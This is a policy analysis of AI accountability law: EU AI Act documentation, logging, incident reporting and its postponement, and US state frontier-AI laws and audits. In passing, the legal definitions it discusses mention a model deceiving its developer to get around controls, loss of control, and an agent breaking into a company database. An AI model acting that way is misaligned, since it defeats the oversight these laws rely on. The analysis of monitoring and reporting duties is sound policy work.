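Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The minimum contents are in Annex IV. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the full list, which includes:

- the system's purpose, its versions, and the hardware and other software it works with
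- how the provider developed it, including any model from another company, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- how the provider tested the system, with test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the accuracy to expect, including for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
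- the arrangements for human oversight, risk management and cybersecurity
- changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it in use

This is much more than most model cards contain. An investigator can also question the people who signed. In the hiring case, the documentation should show whether anyone compared results for men and women again after the March update.

Few people get to read the documentation. The provider writes it for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that certify products), and must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The employer gets instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and known limits. The public can read an entry in an EU database that briefly describes the system, its data and its logic.

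Often no outsider will check the documentation before the system goes on sale. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, biometric systems are currently the only standalone systems that may need certification by a notified body. The provider of the hiring system would compare its own documentation with the Act's requirements and declare that the system complies.

The provider may also lack information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Annex IV and the Act's technical requirements into a checklist for hiring systems. They chose the hardest case, a system built on another company's language model, and concluded that the provider could struggle to get the technical details it needs from that company. The employer would then find it harder to oversee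 the system, and the applicants would bear the consequences. Their analysis uses a simplified example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Article 25 of the Act is meant to close this gap by requiring the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider will receive. The 2026 amendments added this duty to those that carry EU-wide fines.

### Logs and how long to keep them

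Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people notice that the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor it at the organisation that uses it.

The Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must contain at least:

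- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who checked the result

This minimum is fairly useful for investigating a false match but much less useful for a missed one, because the log has to include the input only when the search finds a match. If a system regularly fails to recognise people from one ethnic group, the required records will not include the images it failed to match.

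The Act doesn't specify which fields the hiring system must log. The provider could reasonably conclude that it needs to log the version number and every applicant's rank, since nobody could trace the March problem without them. A less careful provider might log only a daily count of applications and argue that this was enough for monitoring. Technical standards for log contents should eventually narrow what providers can choose to log.

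Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Six months seems short for hiring. An applicant rejected in March may not suspect discrimination until she talks to other applicants in November. By then the employer may have deleted the record of how the system ranked her, perhaps lawfully, although the provider must keep the documentation of how it built the system for 10 years.

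### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination against women applying for jobs could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. Several hundred double refunds of $38 probably wouldn't count as serious harm to property, even if the Act treated the refund agent as high-risk.

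The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

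The first report can be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If an employer discovers the problem first, it has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

### Inspections and fines

National authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used for training and testing, as far as they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after other checks have proved insufficient. Article 21 of the EU AI Act also lets them request logs under the provider's control. For most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office does this work instead.

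A provider that fails to keep the documentation or logs can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to €150,000. Giving the authorities misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

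The list of duties that carry EU-wide fines doesn't include a provider's duty to report incidents, so the penalty for a late report depends mostly on national rules. A provider with no reporting procedure would still break a duty on the list.

### The EU's postponement

The duties to document and log high-risk systems don't apply yet. The original date for standalone systems was 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that and changed the timetable:

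| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not the separate chapter that contains the incident-reporting rule. The reporting rule therefore probably has little effect until those provisions apply.

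*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives official reasons that are mostly practical: the technical standards were late, national governments were slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and certify systems, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Cooley adds that companies were unsure how to show that they complied. A provider could have spent heavily on a logging system in 2026 and found out a year later that the standard required something different.

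Civil society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the proposal when the Commission published it in November 2025, arguing that it weakened protection for fundamental rights. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities also raised concerns about the postponement.

The delay also gives providers 16 more months to launch standalone systems that may never have to meet these duties. Systems already on the market when the rules begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a provider has sold one unit of a type and model before the rules begin, it can keep selling others with the same design. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly could therefore escape these duties for as long as employers use it.

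The argument about missing standards is also weaker for logs than for some other duties. It is hard to prove that a system is accurate enough before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy, but saving each applicant's rank with a date and a version number requires no new standard. The legislators could have kept the original start date for at least that duty.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

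Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the refund agent. They have applied since August 2025, but companies that released models before then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires a model's developer to document how it trained and tested the model and to show this to the AI Office on request. The developer must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and explain it to businesses, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

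The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A company can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. The code asks developers to give outside assessors at least 20 working days. Following it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following an official European standard would.

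Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give it documents or access to a model. But the rules for general-purpose models don't require an automatic log of what a model does. A company has to keep track of serious incidents, but it can only track the ones it notices. The Act also excludes research and testing done before a system or model reaches the market, and some of the failures at frontier developers have happened at that stage.

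### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises these risks as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, crimes the model commits autonomously, or loss of control.

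According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), the framework must cover how the company assesses a model before releasing it or using it extensively internally, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it identifies and responds to incidents. For each new model, the company must publish a report with the intended uses, the restrictions and a summary of the risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, according to a copy of the bill from Sidley, another law firm. This could be important because agents working inside a company may never appear in a public report.

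Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Under the definition the legislature passed in 2025, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into a company's database and hurt nobody would often fall into neither category. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

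The public won't see the incident reports, because California's public-records law doesn't apply to them, according to the text on Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may receive them, possibly with redactions for trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on the incidents every year from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report contains only totals, outsiders will learn how many incidents there were but very little about how to prevent more of them.

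New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California normally allows 15 days to report an incident.

Illinois, unlike the other two, requires independent audits. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large frontier developers to have one every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law has rules on the auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers can't decline the audit if they dislike its terms, as they can with a voluntary assessment.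 The audits' usefulness will depend largely on whether auditors can read transcripts and internal test results, or only check that the company followed its published framework.

States are also working out who is fit to do these audits. California has passed two further laws, one to develop standards for auditors and the other to create a register and bar anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. Few people can assess frontier models now, so the 2028 date may be hard to meet.

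### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

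The deadline is much earlier than Illinois's, but the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the minimum standards. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the date faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no fine under the accord. The auditors would also depend on the companies that hire them, much as METR depends on developers for access.

### The laws side by side

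| Law | What companies must document | What they must log | What they must report, and how fast | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Design, data, tests and risks; keep for ten years | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; keep for at least six months | Serious incidents, 2 to 15 days after becoming aware | National authorities or the AI Office |
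| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training and tests; public summary of training content | No automatic log | Serious incidents "without undue delay", for models with systemic risk | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | No automatic log | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No routine inspections; the attorney general can sue |
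| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | No known duty | Critical incidents within 72 hours | No required annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Safety framework; report on each new model | No known duty | Summaries of risk assessments; safety incidents | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Nothing by law | Nothing by law | Outside auditors that the companies hire |

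Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems clearly require behaviour logs, and they don't apply yet. When they do, they will cover a system that ranks job applicants but not the refund agent, and probably not a frontier developer's coding agents. For most agents, companies will still decide whether to keep logs, unless another law or a contract requires them.

A company needs some record of what its AI system did to report an incident accurately. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident but doesn't require it to have kept the transcript, which makes the reports less reliable. The laws also focus on companies with large revenues or models trained with large amounts of computing power, and neither measure reliably indicates which agents can move money or delete files.

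### Deadlines that start with discovery

The EU's reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers it. A company can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, and under a 15-day rule like California's, a report later that month would have been on time. By then, the EU's minimum retention period for logs could have expired, so a company in the same position might have had no logs left.

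A shorter reporting deadline does little about slow detection. If a company takes 200 days to notice an incident and then has 15 days to report it, the authorities will know within 215 days. Cutting the limit to 72 hours reduces this to 203 days, a drop of less than 6%. If the company instead searched its logs every 30 days and the search caught the incident, the authorities would know within 45 days, even with the 15-day limit.

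A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can also reward companies for not looking for incidents. A company that reviews every transcript will find and have to report more incidents than one that keeps few logs and can truthfully say it knew of none. Published totals could then make the more careful company look more dangerous.

It would be hard to start a reporting deadline before the company learns of the incident, since nobody can report an incident they don't know about. If the deadline ran from the incident, companies would be penalized for failures that even good monitoring would miss, and they could end up reporting every odd transcript just in case.

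A better remedy is to require companies to look for incidents. The EU Act partly does this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, and deployers to monitor them in use. In California, a developer's framework has to describe how it identifies incidents, and the attorney general can act if the developer doesn't follow it, but the framework could still promise very little. The law could go further and treat a company as aware of an incident once its logs contain evidence that a reasonable search would have found. It could also require every report to include both the date of the event and the date of discovery. This would cost companies almost nothing and would show regulators which ones are slow to discover incidents.

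### Trust but verify

The main argument for the American approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawmakers may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do so that public bodies can check it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before the state passed SB 53.

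*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's experience supports this, since a law that named the best tests of 2025 would now require tests that the company's models pass too easily.

Still, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It requires documents and incident reports, but no auditor has to examine the evidence behind them. Singer and colleagues see the law as a first step, and acknowledge that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors now have a direct interest in the outcome, since one of its writers has joined the California office that receives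 incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Others think the law is too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no emergency powers. If an incident report showed that a catastrophe was about to happen, officials would have no new authority to stop it. ARI argues that any federal law should let experts plan for such an emergency and act quickly. That seems right for the most serious cases, because a 24-hour warning is useful only if somebody can act on it.

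### The case against heavy duties

Opponents of heavier duties worry most about cost and delay. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI because it fears too much regulation will hold back development. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes investors and founders in San Francisco as delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. A start-up with ten employees can't spare someone to write documentation as easily as a large rival can. Differing state rules add to the work, as do incident reports that might expose trade secrets.

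These concerns are reasonable, but they apply less to the laws states have actually passed. Most founders run companies with far less than $500 million in revenue, so the main duties in California and New York wouldn't apply to them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do apply to small companies, which is why the Act lets them use a simpler documentation form and sets lower maximum fines for them.

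Not all of the largest developers want lighter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that already does most of what a law would require has less to lose from it, and may want its competitors to have to do the same.

The cost argument is also much stronger for some duties than for others. Documenting every design choice takes skilled people a lot of time, and an outside audit takes even more, but storing text logs costs the refund agent's provider about $72 a month. A law that required only six months of logs, for any agent that can spend other people's money, would burden the provider little and would have let the shop find the cause of the double refunds.
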